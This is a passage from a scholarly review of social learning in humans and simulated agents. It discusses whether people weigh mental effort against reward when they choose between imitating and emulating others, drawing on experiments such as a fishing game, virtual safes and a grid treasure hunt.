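The experiment supports the claim that changing environments favour advice about goals. It gives weaker support to the claim that stable environments favour advice about actions because such advice saves thought. A participant who knew only the best fish had to use some of the 12 turns to find the bait that caught it, and every wrong choice lowered the chance that their message would survive. Advice naming the bait therefore saved exploration, but nobody measured how hard participants thought, and a message naming both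 the bait and the fish would have taken only a little longer to read. Mentions of the fish may have disappeared from messages in the stable environment simply because nothing favoured keeping them.

### Learning an expert's map without reading the expert's mind

*No Evidence for Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Social Learning Strategies* (Levy, Roberts-Gaal and Cushman, 2025) found no sign that people emulate more when more money is at stake, and it gives two reasons to doubt that emulation is always harder than imitation. First, several studies suggest that people automatically keep track of what others think, even when it has nothing to do with the task. Second, other primates mostly copy goals, while only humans imitate in fine detail, which is surprising if imitation is easier.

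A learner may also be able to acquire an expert's understanding without inferring it. Uchiyama and colleagues proposed that imitation changes what the learner experiences, and that the learner then uses ordinary learning to build a model of the world from these experiences. They call this "model-based assimilation" and describe it as a resource-rational alternative to inferring another person's beliefs.

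Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, simulated a process of this kind. Each learner moved around a 10-by-10 grid with walls, looking for four reward squares worth 0, 25, 50 and 75 points. The learner lost 1 point for each step that did not reach a reward, and a round ended when it found a reward or had taken 40 steps. For the first ten rounds, the learner could watch an expert that had practised in the same grid for 120 rounds. The learner then played ten more rounds alone.

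Model-free learners stored a value for every move from every square. Model-based learners also kept a map of where each move led, and after each real move they rehearsed some remembered moves to update their values. Each time a move led to a square, the learner's belief that it would do so again rose by a fraction η of its distance from 1. If η were 0.5, a belief that started at 0 would rise to 0.5 after the move had led there once, 0.75 after twice and about 0.88 after three times.

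Learners used the expert in one of two ways, both similar to rules that Witt and colleagues tested:

- Decision biasing made the learner more likely to step towards the square where it had last seen the expert.
- Value shaping added a fixed bonus to the learner's value for any move that the expert made, from the square where the expert made it.

Neither rule has the learner guess what the expert wants or knows, and the expert never passes on its map directly. But a learner that follows the expert visits the same squares and tries the same moves, so it builds a similar map from its own experience. By the end, the maps of model-based learners that had watched the expert were closer to the expert's than the maps of those that had practised alone. The resemblance was strongest near the rewards. The learners that had watched the expert also scored higher than the solo learners in the rounds without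 the expert, even when Keßler and colleagues moved the starting squares.

Model-free learners that simply copied the expert through decision biasing did well while they had the expert to follow, but once it was gone they did worse than model-free learners that had never seen an expert. They knew little about the grid away from the expert's routes and had no map to plan with. Model-free learners that used value shaping kept up their performance without the expert, because they had already learned from the bonuses which moves were good.

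A model-based learner does a good deal of computation to maintain a map and rehearse moves, but it would do the same if it were alone. Value shaping adds only one small calculation for each move it sees, so learning socially can require very little extra computation, even when the learner ends up with a detailed model of the world. Decision biasing requires more computation for model-based learners, because they use their maps to plan a route to the expert.

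Keßler and colleagues didn't penalise computation or include a learner that infers the expert's beliefs, so their simulations cannot show how much computation the simple rules save or how much accuracy they lose. The walls also stayed in place throughout, so the simulations didn't test whether the learners could use what they had learned in a grid with different walls.

There is some evidence that people use a rule like value shaping. In Najar, Bonnet and colleagues (2020), *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation*, participants repeatedly chose between two symbols, one of which won more often. Between their own choices, they saw which symbol another player, actually a computer, chose, but not whether it won. When the computer usually chose the better symbol, the model that fitted most people best treated each symbol it chose as if that symbol had won for the participant.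 This model outperformed one in which participants inferred the other player's preferences. The result held in two small experiments and a larger one with 302 people. But understanding the other player helps little when the task is only to find the better of two symbols, so people may infer more in richer tasks.

In their simulations, Keßler and colleagues set most of the learners' parameters to the values that earned the most points while the expert was present. When they did this for the learning rates too, the rates fell so low that the learners hardly learned from their own experience and did badly once they were alone. Keßler and colleagues therefore used the learning rates of solo learners instead. This matters for the analogy with resource rationality because a learner that only cares about its current rewards may have little reason to build its own map while it has an expert to follow.

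### What people fail to understand when others have the answer

Derex and Boyd (2018), in *Social information can potentiate understanding despite inhibiting cognitive effort*, found something similar in people. They asked 176 students to open a series of virtual safes by placing four keys in four slots. Only one of the 24 possible orders opened each safe, and a hidden rule about matching colours determined which. The rule was the same for every safe, so anyone who worked it out could open each remaining safe on the first try. Participants had 40 attempts and earned 50 cents for each safe they opened.

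Some students played alone and others in groups of four. Whenever a group member opened a safe, the others who had not yet opened it saw the solution. After 30 attempts, Derex and Boyd stopped showing these solutions without warning. The table shows their estimates for the version with an easier rule.

| | Alone | In a group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of opening a safe at attempt 30 | 34% | 99% |
| Chance of opening a safe at attempt 40 | 42% | 57% |
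| Chance of stating the rule afterwards | 40% | 54% |

Group members almost always succeeded while they could see one another's solutions, but succeeded much less often once they couldn't. By then they had opened an average of 18 safes, and only about half of them could state the rule. They still did better than the solo players, but the difference was not statistically reliable.

Derex and Boyd then estimated how many correct solutions people needed before they had a better-than-even chance of knowing the rule. Solo players needed three. Group members needed seven while everyone was still searching, and 23 if someone who had found the rule was constantly supplying the answers. They conclude that seeing other people's solutions reduced the effort participants put into understanding those solutions.

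They also considered whether group members learned less because they saw too few failures, which can help rule out wrong ideas. They think this is unlikely because they designed the task so that several correct solutions would rule out the alternatives. Group members who saw more solutions were also more likely to find the rule.

Another explanation, which is harder to rule out, is that some group members may have needed more solutions because they had less time to think about each one, not because they were less willing to think. Someone who tries the orders at random without repeating any needs about 12 attempts to open a safe, so solo players usually had many attempts in which to think about each solution before they got the next one. Group members received solutions faster. Solo players who were close to working out the rule would also have opened more safes because of it, which makes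 their solutions look more instructive than they were.

If group members did think less, this was a reasonable choice given what they knew. They earned money for opening safes and nothing for understanding them, and they opened nearly every safe while they had help. Anyone who had worked out the rule would have opened all ten remaining safes, so group members who hadn't worked it out earned less after the help ended. Of the experiments discussed so far, this one comes closest to showing that copying saves thought. But copying also spared group members many failed attempts, and Derex and Boyd inferred effort from how quickly people learned the rule and did not measure it separately.

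Seeing other people's solutions clearly helped when the rule was harder. Of the 40 solo players, only three worked out the rule, and 28 per cent never opened a safe. In groups, about a third of the participants could state the rule, although they had also seen many solutions without understanding them. Groups benefited from each member's lucky guesses, and in every group that found the rule, the first person to do so had already seen other members' solutions.

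If the members had worked separately and succeeded at the solo players' rate, about four of the 14 groups would have been expected to include someone who found the rule, but eight did. Although the numbers are small, the extra information seems to have more than made up for any loss of effort. The advantage was access to solutions that people would probably not have found alone, as in Boyd and Richerson's 1996 model.

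Derex and Boyd argue that copying without understanding can help a culture in the long run. Useful practices can spread even if nobody knows why they work, until they reach someone who can explain them. But bad practices can last in the same way. *Social learning preserves both useful and useless theories* (Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of early aircraft turbines, in which engineers attached the blades at a point that made the disc holding them overheat. The flaw went unnoticed for many years, during which engineers had to make the disc from a heavier, more expensive and less reliable steel.

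## Does a larger reward make people learn from others more carefully?

Mental effort is hard to measure, but there is an indirect way to find out whether people treat it as a cost. An experimenter can raise the reward for a right answer and see whether people think harder. Suppose careful thought raises the chance of winning a prize worth S by an amount g, and the effort is worth k to the person making it. Careful thought is then worthwhile when

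g × S > k

If g is 0.2 and k is 1, careful thought is worthwhile only when the prize is worth more than 5. If careful thought doesn't improve the chance of winning, no prize is large enough to justify it. Someone who weighs costs against benefits should therefore think harder when the prize is larger, but only in tasks where thinking helps.

### Planning in individual learning

In *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems*, Kool, Gershman and Cushman (2017) tested this prediction on people learning alone. Players flew spaceships to planets, where they collected rewards that changed over time. The researchers examined how much players planned, using their knowledge of where each spaceship went, and how much they just repeated choices that had earned rewards before.

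In one version of the game, players could earn more by planning. Each turn began in one of two places, each with its own pair of spaceships, and a given spaceship always flew to the same planet. A player who repeated rewarded choices learned only about the spaceship that had just led to a reward, while a player who planned could work out that a spaceship leaving from the other place went to the same planet. In the other version, spaceships went to their usual planet only 70 per cent of the time and planets gave rewards unpredictably. Simulated players who planned earned no more in this version than those who didn't.

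At the start of each turn, players saw whether the rewards would be normal or five times as large. *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2018) reports that high stakes increased planning in the first version but not in the second. The supplement to *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems* reports an analysis that let every parameter vary with the stakes. In the first version, where planning increased rewards, its median weight in players' choices rose from 0.65 to 0.87 (p = 0.002). In the second, where planning did not increase rewards, the median rose from 0.17 to 0.31, but the change was not statistically reliable (p = 0.63). Players in both versions followed their own estimates of value more consistently when the stakes were high, so those in the second version had noticed the stakes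 but still did not reliably plan more.

Later work mostly agrees. *Need for cognition does not account for individual differences in metacontrol* also reports more planning at high stakes, and less planning when participants had to keep learning how the task worked. But the effect may not hold for everyone. In *Impaired arbitration between reward-related decision-making strategies in Alcohol Users*, higher stakes increased planning among people who did not drink alcohol but not among those who did.

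Levy and colleagues applied the same reasoning to social learning, treating emulation as the counterpart of planning and imitation as the counterpart of habit. If people weigh costs against benefits when they learn from others, they should emulate more and imitate less when rewards are high.

### Choosing the more reliable strategy

Levy and colleagues adapted their task from *Neuro-computational account of arbitration between imitation and emulation during human observational learning* (Charpentier, Iigaya and O'Doherty, 2019), which proposed a different rule for choosing between the two strategies. In that study, sixty people, in two groups of 30, played with three slot machines while in a brain scanner. Each machine gave out green, red and blue tokens in proportions shown on its front. Only one colour was worth money at any time, and that colour changed without warning.

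On two thirds of the trials, participants watched another player who knew which colour was valuable and always chose accordingly. On the rest, they chose for themselves. One machine was out of order on each trial, and which one it was could change from trial to trial. An emulator works out which colour the other player wants and picks the available machine that gives the most of it. An imitator repeats the player's earlier choices. Participants saw which token the player got but not what it was worth, so they could not just learn which machines had paid out.

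Charpentier and colleagues found signs that people use both emulation and imitation. The best model combined emulation with the simplest form of imitation, which repeats the player's most recent available choice. It predicted about 76 per cent of choices by people whose data had not been used to fit it, compared with about 68 per cent for emulation alone. In this model, people rely on emulation when its predictions are reliable and on imitation when they are not.

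This rule is based on confidence and has no term for effort or reward. Multiplying every prize by ten would not make anyone surer of which colour the other player wants, so the rule predicts that larger rewards have no effect. Kool and colleagues made the same point about similar rules for individual learning, which cannot explain why their players planned more when rewards were larger.

The slot-machine task can't show which account is right. In an earlier version of the model, the average weight on emulation in the first group was 0.60 when the valuable colour changed often and the machines differed clearly, and 0.47 when the colour was stable and the machines were more alike. But Charpentier and colleagues note that emulation was least reliable when the valuable colour was hardest to work out. Emulation also gains people less when the machines are alike, because choosing the right one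 matters less. People might have emulated less in those blocks because it was unreliable, difficult or not worth much.

### Boats, fish and an informed mentor

Levy and colleagues replaced the machines with three fishing boats and the tokens with three kinds of fish. Each boat usually caught one kind and occasionally another, and participants were told which kinds these were. Only one kind was valuable at a time, and a virtual mentor always knew which. Two of the three boats were available on each trial. Participants watched the mentor choose on about 65 per cent of trials and chose for themselves on the others.

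In their model of emulation, the observer has a degree of belief P(i) that fish i is valuable. Because the valuable fish may have changed since the last trial, this belief first becomes

P′(i) = λP(i) + (1 − λ)(1 − P(i))/2

where λ is the probability, as the observer sees it, that nothing has changed. The observer then watches the mentor, rules out every fish for which the other boat would have been better, and rescales the remaining beliefs so that they add up to 1. The value of a boat is the chance that it catches each fish multiplied by the belief that this fish is valuable, summed over the three fish.

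In one-step imitation, the boat that the mentor last chose has a value of 1 and the others have a value of 0. If that boat isn't available, the observer picks at random. Levy and colleagues also tried a more gradual kind of imitation, in which a boat's value rises a little each time the mentor chooses it and falls each time the mentor rejects it.

Every block opened with three observations and then a choice on which the strategies disagreed. The boats in this illustration have the same kind of catches as theirs:

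| | Trout | Perch | Pike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat A | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Boat B | 20% | 0% | 80% |
| Boat C | 0% | 80% | 20% |

Suppose trout are valuable. The mentor first chooses B over C, which rules out perch. The mentor then chooses A over C, which makes sense only if trout are valuable. Finally, the mentor chooses B over C again. If λ is 0.8, the emulator is now 89 per cent sure that trout are valuable and 11 per cent sure that pike are.

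The participant now chooses between A and B. The emulator values A at about 0.71 and B at about 0.27, because the mentor chose B only when A was unavailable. Both kinds of imitator choose B, because the mentor has chosen it twice, including the last time. If trout are still valuable, the emulator catches one four times as often as the imitators.

A person weighing costs and benefits has no reason to make an extra effort that brings no extra reward, so Levy and colleagues used simulations to find out when emulation earns more than imitation. Its advantage over gradual imitation was greatest when the valuable fish changed every five to ten trials. When changes were much rarer, gradual imitation had time to find the right boats, and when they were much more frequent, neither strategy worked well. Emulation's advantage over one-step imitation was greatest when changes were rare. Its advantage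 over both was larger when boats caught their usual fish more reliably. In the experiment, the valuable fish changed every six or seven trials.

### What the participants did

Each participant played 136 trials in eight blocks of 17. Half of the blocks were "festival days", on which a valuable fish earned ten times as much as on ordinary days. A pink frame and festival icons marked these blocks, and participants had to answer a question about the higher value before they began. They could earn a bonus of up to $3.50. If earning the full bonus required getting a valuable fish on every turn, each fish was worth about 13 cents on festival days and just over 1 cent on ordinary days.

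Levy and colleagues preregistered their main analysis and recruited 300 people. They excluded 25 for choosing little better than at random and 44 for repeatedly failing the comprehension questions, and lost the data of another five to a server fault. Most of the remaining 226 favoured emulation. On average, 62% of a participant's diagnostic choices fitted emulation.

Higher stakes made no detectable difference to these choices. The estimated effect on the log-odds of an emulation-type choice was −0.02, with a standard error of 0.12 (p = 0.842). There could still be a small effect. If 62 per cent of choices fitted emulation at low stakes, the 95 per cent interval for high stakes would run from about 56 to 67 per cent. The pattern was the same when Levy and colleagues loosened their exclusion rules or included everyone.

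They also fitted their models to all of the choices. In the table, a lower score is better, and the score includes a penalty for extra parameters.

| Model | Same weights at all stakes | Weights vary with stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Emulation only | 15,102 | |
| Gradual imitation only | 15,961 | |
| One-step imitation only | 16,671 | |
| Emulation and gradual imitation | 15,106 | 15,209 |
| Emulation and one-step imitation | 14,670 | 14,795 |

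As in the slot-machine task, a mixture of emulation and one-step imitation did best. Letting the mixture vary with the stakes improved the fit slightly, but not enough to justify the extra parameter. In that version, the weight on emulation was 0.64 at low stakes and 0.63 at high stakes.

### Why the stakes may not have mattered

Levy and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that emulation was too easy in this game. Planning in individual learning is demanding partly because people have to learn how the task works and then use that knowledge. Here, participants knew what each boat caught and only had to work out which fish the mentor wanted. If k is close to zero, emulation is worthwhile even for a fish worth one cent, so someone who emulates at both reward levels is still resource-rational.

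A stronger version of this explanation is that people infer others' goals automatically, as they may do with others' thoughts. In that case, a larger reward might have no effect even in more difficult tasks, at least as long as people can still infer the goal.

Neither explanation easily accounts for the participants who didn't emulate. If emulation took almost no effort and earned more, its weight should have been closer to 1 than to 0.64. Levy and colleagues suggest that people may have fallen back on copying the last choice when their attention lapsed or they couldn't make sense of the mentor. But resource rationality counts attention as a resource, and people who ration it should lapse less often when a fish is worth ten times as much. Confusion about the mentor fits the result better, because a higher reward doesn't make the mentor's choices easier to understand.

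Another possibility is that people weigh costs and benefits when learning alone but not when learning from others. Levy and colleagues consider this less plausible, though they see some support for it in *Heterogeneity in strategy use during arbitration between experiential and observational learning* (Charpentier, Wu and colleagues, 2024). They cite that study as finding that reward size did not affect the balance between individual and social learning, but the study's results are more mixed.

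In two online samples of 126 and 493 people, participants could learn which of two tokens was better from their own rewards or from watching a better-informed player. Varying how much the size of the rewards fluctuated did not reliably change which source they used, but after a reward of more than 25 points, people relied considerably more on their own experience than after a smaller one. Neither manipulation tests the effect of stakes, because participants weren't told beforehand that a choice was worth more. People may repeat a choice after a large reward simply because the reward was memorable. The study also compared learning alone with learning from others, rather than different ways of learning from others.

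The study gives a reason to be careful with averages, because people learned in different ways. A model in which people shift between sources as each becomes more or less reliable best described 21 per cent of the first sample and 27 per cent of the second. Others used a fixed mixture of sources or a single source, and some didn't seem to learn at all. If only a minority of the people in the fishing game adjusted their effort to the stakes, the average effect would be small and easy to miss.

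The design of the fishing game may also have made it hard to discover that emulation earned more. Kool and colleagues suggest that people learn what each way of deciding is worth from the rewards it has brought them, minus its costs. Participants saw which fish they caught but did not learn what they had earned until the end of a block, so they could hardly tell which choices had earned more. Some may never have noticed that emulation did better, and a higher reward would then give them no reason to use it more.

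Finally, Charpentier and colleagues' reliability rule predicts this null result. The mentor's choices were equally informative on festival days and ordinary days, so emulation was equally reliable. The result can't establish the rule, because the other explanations also predict no difference.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Levy and colleagues propose making the mentor's goal harder to infer, or making it less obvious which boat catches what. If participants had to learn what each boat caught, a higher reward might lead them to plan more about boats, as it already does when people learn alone. That would not show that inferring another person's goal takes mental effort. To test this, an experimenter would have to make only the inference harder.

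One way would be to have six kinds of fish instead of three in some blocks, so that observers have more possible goals to track. The mentor's choices would still have to identify the valuable fish equally well in both kinds of block, and emulation would have to bring the same gain. Otherwise difficulty would again be confounded with unreliability or a smaller benefit, as in the slot-machine task. Each kind of block would come with low and high stakes. A longer practice period in which participants saw their earnings would let them learn that emulation pays.

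Kool, Gershman and Cushman ran a similar test of individual learning in *Planning Complexity Registers as a Cost in Metacontrol*. They added an extra choice to some trials of their spaceship game, and the weight of planning at the start of a trial fell from 0.70 to 0.50. To check whether players were unable or just unwilling to plan, the researchers gave another group more training and time, and occasionally announced a huge reward on one planet, which players had to plan to reach. Even players who got all of these special trials right planned less on ordinary trials when planning was more complex. In the fishing game, the equivalent would be an occasional large prize for naming the fish that the mentor was after.

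The explanations then lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | Does emulation become rarer with six fish? | Do high stakes bring it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Emulation was too easy with three fish | Yes | Yes |
| People read goals automatically | No | There is nothing to bring back |
| People don't weigh costs and benefits in social learning | Yes | No |
| People follow only the reliability rule | No, if they are equally sure of the goal | No |

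Automatic goal reading and the reliability rule make the same predictions here. A second manipulation, in which the mentor sometimes chooses wrongly, could distinguish them. The mentor's errors would make people less sure of the goal without giving them more to work out. Under the reliability rule, people should then emulate less.

The extra difficulty would need careful adjustment, because a moderately harder fishing game might make people emulate more. In *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty*, an experiment on individual learning, people tended to plan more as the task became more complex, and fell back on habit only when it was both complex and uncertain. It would therefore be safer to use several levels of difficulty than two. The same participants should also play the spaceship game. If higher stakes made them plan more in that game but never made them emulate more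 in the fishing game, however hard the inference was, that would be good evidence that people do not weigh costs and benefits in social learning as they do when learning alone.

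## Deciding when watching someone else is worth the cost

In the fishing game, participants watched the mentor on about two thirds of the trials, whether they wanted to or not. Outside the laboratory, people usually have to decide whether to watch, and watching takes time that they could spend on something else. Most models of social learning leave this decision out. Rogers's model does include a penalty for copying, but individuals that inherit copying keep doing it even when the penalty outweighs the benefit.

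Some newer models assign a cost to social information, and the learner decides case by case whether the information is worth it. These models come closer to a direct test of resource rationality than the evolutionary models do, because they specify both the costs and how the learner weighs them. The type of cost varies. In the best-tested model, the learner loses points in a game for time spent watching. In another, the cost is for gathering information, and in a third, it is for the memory needed to keep track of other people.

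### A treasure hunt in which watching costs points

Following other diners to a popular Italian restaurant does not help someone who wants Asian food. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* to argue that people must use theory of mind, the ability to consider what others want and know, before deciding whether to watch them. Their account of this decision, Rational Mentalizing, combines theory of mind with a comparison of costs.

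The test was a treasure hunt on a grid. The player has to reach a particular chest, and a red or blue barrier may stand in the way. To pass a barrier, the player needs an amulet of the same colour. Only one wizard of that colour has them, and the player doesn't know which. A computer-controlled expert knows, and is on its way to a chest of its own. At each step the player either moves, while the expert stands still, or watches the expert move one step. The two never compete, since a wizard who has given the expert an amulet will still give one to the player.

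Ying and colleagues extended the work in July 2026 with four new experiments in which each move costs 3 points, asking a wizard costs 5, and watching somebody take one step costs 1. The player starts each map with enough points for the best possible route plus about 20 more, and leftover points count towards a bonus of up to $2.

### The calculation

The model compares two costs. One is the cost of setting off now and trying the wizards in turn, nearest first. The other is the expected cost of watching for a while and then setting off:

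expected cost of watching = Σ pᵢ × (c × Tᵢ + Cᵢ)

Each i is a guess about which chest the expert wants and which wizard it knows to have the amulet, and pᵢ is the probability of that guess. Tᵢ is the number of steps the player would have to watch, if the guess were true, before learning which wizard to visit or finding out that the guess was wrong. The cost of watching one step is c, and Cᵢ is the cost of the player's own route afterwards. If the sum is less than the cost of setting off now, the player watches one step, updates the probabilities and compares again. When there are several characters to watch, the player watches the one with the lowest sum.

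The probabilities come from the expert's movements. The model assumes that the expert usually takes the shortest route but sometimes makes a mistake. Suppose there is a wizard on each side of the expert, and the expert steps left. If the expert also loses 3 points per step, then under the model's settings it is about 20 times as likely to step towards the wizard it wants as away from it. A player who began with even odds is now 95 per cent sure that the expert wants the wizard on the left, and the model treats a guess as settled once it passes 95 per cent.

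Suppose a player needs a blue amulet, and there are two blue wizards, one three steps to the left and one three steps to the right. The chest is five steps from each of them. Under the game's point values, a player who knows which wizard to visit spends 14 points getting the amulet and 15 reaching the chest, 29 in all. A player who visits the wrong wizard first spends 52.

| Situation | Cost of setting off now | Expected cost of watching first | Better choice |
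|---|---|---|---|
| The expert certainly needs a blue amulet and will reveal the right wizard in 4 steps | 52 | 33 | Watch |
| There is one chance in three that the expert needs a blue amulet. If it doesn't, 2 steps will show this | 52 | 47 | Watch |
| The wizards are only one step away on either side, and the expert will take 12 steps to reveal the right one | 34 | 35 | Set off |

In the second situation, the player watches two steps. If the expert turns out to want something else, the player has lost 2 points, stops watching, and tries the wizards alone. If watching cost 3 points a step instead of 1, the expected cost of watching would be 52.3, and the player should set off at once.

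The figure of 52 comes from Ying and colleagues' formula, which adds up the points for visiting every wizard who might have the amulet. A real player can stop at the right wizard and would spend 40.5 points on average. The formula therefore overstates the points spent exploring alone, which should, if anything, make the model watch too much.

### How well the calculation fits people

In the first version, Ying and colleagues recruited 222 people online and excluded 16 whose final score was below zero. Each participant played 10 of 54 maps. The number of steps people watched on a map correlated at 0.83 with the model's prediction. Two halves of the participants correlated with each other at 0.80, so a better model could explain little more.

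They also removed parts of the model to see whether each was necessary. One simulated player inferred the expert's goal but watched whenever it expected to learn something, without weighing the cost. Another weighed the cost but assumed the expert wanted the same chest. A third neither inferred the goal nor weighed the cost, and watched until the expert reached a wizard or stopped.

| | Average steps per map | Average points spent |
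|---|---|---|
| Infers goals and weighs costs | 37.2 | 76.7 |
| Infers goals only | 39.4 | 78.9 |
| Weighs costs only | 44.2 | 83.7 |
| Does neither | 46.4 | 86.0 |
| People | 37.9 | 77.4 |

The number of points is about 39.5 higher than the number of steps in every row. We would expect this if all the players moved about equally far and differed only in how long they watched, at one point per step. If so, the player that inferred goals without weighing costs watched about two steps too many per map.

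Some of the extra watching by the player that ignored costs was pointless. On one map, players needed a red amulet, and the expert's movements could only reveal something about the blue one. Most people and the full model didn't watch, but the player that ignored costs watched to find out which blue wizard had the amulet. On another map, the wizards were close to the player and far from the expert. Most people went straight to the wizards, while the player that ignored costs stayed to watch.

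The 2026 experiments included 298 people after exclusions and made the decision harder in stages. The table shows the correlation between the number of steps each simulated player watched and the number people watched. Where there were two characters to watch, it gives a separate correlation for each.

| | One expert, one chest | One expert, three chests | Two experts | Expert, novice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
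| Infers goals and weighs costs | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.90, 0.93 | 0.90, 0.95 |
| Infers goals only | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.47, 0.27 | 0.25, 0.23 |
| Weighs costs only | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.61, 0.36 | 0.57, 0.33 |
| Does neither | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.40, 0.25 | 0.24, −0.41 |

A correlation can be high even when a model is wrong about the amount of watching, so Ying and colleagues also used a measure that penalises this error. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the full model scored 0.89 over all four experiments, and none of the other models scored above 0.21. They chose all the model's settings beforehand and did not adjust them to fit people's choices.

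The last experiment is the most informative, because it separates being knowledgeable from being worth watching. The novice knew no more than the player, and went to the nearest blue wizard, then to the next, until it found the amulet. Players no longer saw whether a wizard had handed anything over, so they had to infer it from where the novice went next. With two wizards, that one movement would be enough to locate the amulet. If the novice headed for the chest, the first wizard had the amulet, and if it headed for the other wizard, that one did. With six wizards, the same movement would usually rule out just one of them. People watched the novice when there were few wizards and it stood near one, and switched to the expert when there were many. If they had followed a rule such as "copy the expert", they would have watched the expert on both kinds of map.

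These results are good evidence that people consider both other people's goals and the cost of watching, but weaker evidence that they carry out this particular calculation. The simulated player that weighed costs without inferring goals decided only once, at the start of each map, so it was not a strong competitor. A player with a rough rule, such as watching only when the wizards are far away and stopping once the expert has clearly turned towards one, might have come much closer to the full model. The cost of watching was also the same in all four experiments, which varied only the maps. Nobody has checked whether people watch less when that cost rises, as the model predicts.

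### Why people watch slightly more than the model

People watched slightly more than the full model in all the experiments. In the first version, they took about 0.7 more steps per map. The extra watching is more surprising because the formula overestimates the cost of exploring alone, which should have pushed the model towards watching.

In 2025 Ying and colleagues suggested that people may suspect the expert's last step was a mistake and wait one or two more steps to be sure. In the example with a wizard on each side, one more step cannot help a player who trusts the model's probabilities, since even a step back to the right would only make the odds even again. A player who trusts them less has more reason to wait. In the later experiments, much of the gap between people and the model came from maps where the model watched only one character and people occasionally looked at the other too.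 Ying and colleagues list three possible reasons: doubt about one's own reading of other people, curiosity, and a general preference for extra evidence.

Morin and colleagues found the opposite pattern, in which people make too little use of others. But watching had the lowest cost of any action in the treasure hunt, and the players had no opinion of their own to defend. They also knew which characters were experts, whereas participants in most advice-taking experiments know little about the person whose answer they see.

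### Points and mental effort

Ying and colleagues (2026) write in their introduction that using theory of mind to learn from others has a cognitive cost, and that people may prefer to explore alone when this cost is too high. However, their model assigns costs only to steps and questions. At every step, the simulated player considers every combination of goal and wizard (12 per character, with three chests and four wizards) at no cost. People who follow the model are therefore resource-rational only in the wide sense.

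The first version of the game lets us estimate how much effort the calculation would be worth. Inferring the expert's goal saved a player who already weighed costs about 7 points out of 84, and weighing costs saved a player who already inferred goals about 2 points out of 79. If we also subtracted points for thinking, following Lieder and Griffiths's formula, weighing costs would be worthwhile for the second player only if it took very little thought.

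People seem to have made both refinements anyway, which suggests that neither was hard for them. Levy and colleagues suspected that inferring the mentor's goal in their fishing game was also easy. If it had taken much effort, one might expect people to watch less than a model that treats the inference as effortless, but they watched more.

The extra watching could instead be a way to avoid mental effort, because a player who keeps watching until the expert reaches a wizard doesn't have to predict anything. A memory task would help separate the two explanations, as it would in the Minecraft game. If people watch to avoid thinking, they should watch for longer during the memory task, especially on maps where a clever observer could stop early. If they find it tiring to watch and interpret others, they should watch less and explore more.

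### Older knowledge and current knowledge

A learner who has decided to learn from others may still have to choose between generations. *A resource rational analysis of when (not) to trust your elders* considers a learner who has inherited "cultural" information from earlier generations and can also find out what peers currently know. The inherited information may rest on more experience, but it may be out of date. The paper uses a highly simplified world to work out how the learner ought to balance the two sources when gathering information is costly, rather than to describe what people do. It varies the age of the inherited information, how fast the environment changes, how reliable peers are and the cost of gathering information. It also explores how cognitive limits could bias the learner.

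A much simpler invented example shows how these factors combine. Elders' advice was right 95 per cent of the time when they formed it, and the learner has it for free. Each year there is some chance that the environment changes and makes it useless. Peers have up-to-date but less reliable knowledge, and asking them costs something. The right answer is worth 10. If the learner must rely on one source, peers are the better choice once the elders' advice is older than this:

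| | Environment changes in 2% of years | Environment changes in 10% of years |
|---|---|---|
| Peers are right 70% of the time and cost 1 | 23 years | 4 years |
| Peers are right 90% of the time and cost 1 | 9 years | 2 years |
| Peers are right 70% of the time and cost 3 | 43 years | 8 years |

Raising the cost of asking from 1 to 3 nearly doubles the age at which the learner should stop trusting the elders, even though both sources are as accurate as before. A model in which all social information has zero cost would not show this effect. Learners can keep following an old tradition that they know is probably out of date because checking it with their contemporaries is too much trouble.

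The example assumes that elders started out with better information. *When does selection favor learning from the old?* (Deffner and McElreath, 2022) adds age classes to Rogers's model to show how this could happen. Young individuals either learn alone, which lowers their chance of surviving to adulthood, or copy one of two adults, and they may prefer the older or the younger. If the right behaviour helps adults survive, those who have it are more likely to reach old age, an effect Deffner and McElreath call "demographic filtering".

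For a population of individual learners, the share of age class i that has the right behaviour is

(1 − u)^(i−1) × s₁^(i−1) z / (s₁^(i−1) z + s₀^(i−1) (1 − z))

where u is the chance that the environment changes in one time step, z is the chance that individual learning succeeds, and s₁ and s₀ are the chances of surviving a time step with and without the right behaviour. The first factor falls with age because old knowledge goes out of date, and the fraction rises because the badly informed die sooner. With z = 0.5, s₁ = 0.93 and s₀ = 0.85, which are values that Deffner and McElreath use, the formula gives:

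| Age class | u = 0.01 | u = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52% | 50% |
| 10 | 63% | 44% |
| 25 | 70% | 26% |

Older individuals are better informed in the slowly changing environment but much worse informed in the faster-changing one. Deffner and McElreath conclude that older age classes do better when the environment is stable and the right behaviour is hard to acquire but important for survival.

In their simulations, however, learners evolved a preference for copying older individuals only when copying was prone to error. A preference for younger ones could serve as a compromise between learning alone and copying, presumably because young adults have learned more recently. Adding age classes also did not remove Rogers's paradox, at least when learning alone always succeeded and copiers chose adults at random.

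This model assigns no cost to copying or to comparing the ages of the two adults. The preference for old or young therefore depends entirely on who is better informed, and not on the cost of finding out, which made such a difference in the invented example.

Such a preference could also develop within a lifetime. As the environment became more variable, Schultner and colleagues' simulated learners put less weight on other people's age and past success and more on the payoffs others were currently earning.

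The evidence from real societies is only suggestive. Deffner and McElreath cite the anthropologist Margaret Mead's argument that the young look to their elders when society changes slowly. The Samburu, pastoralists in Kenya, greatly value the opinions of older people, while in Western societies since the 1960s many young people have looked to their peers. This fits the models, but these societies differ in more than the speed of change, and elders may have power as well as knowledge. An experiment could vary the speed of change and the price of asking peers separately.

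### The cost of keeping track of other people

Choosing whom to learn from requires knowing something about the candidates, and that knowledge takes up memory. A diner who wanted to use friends' restaurant choices well would have to remember each friend's tastes. Taylor-Davies and Lucas (2023), in *Balancing utility and cognitive cost in social representation*, treat the amount of detail to remember as a choice with costs and benefits. They define the value of a description χ of other people as

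(1 − λ) × U(χ) − λ × C(χ)

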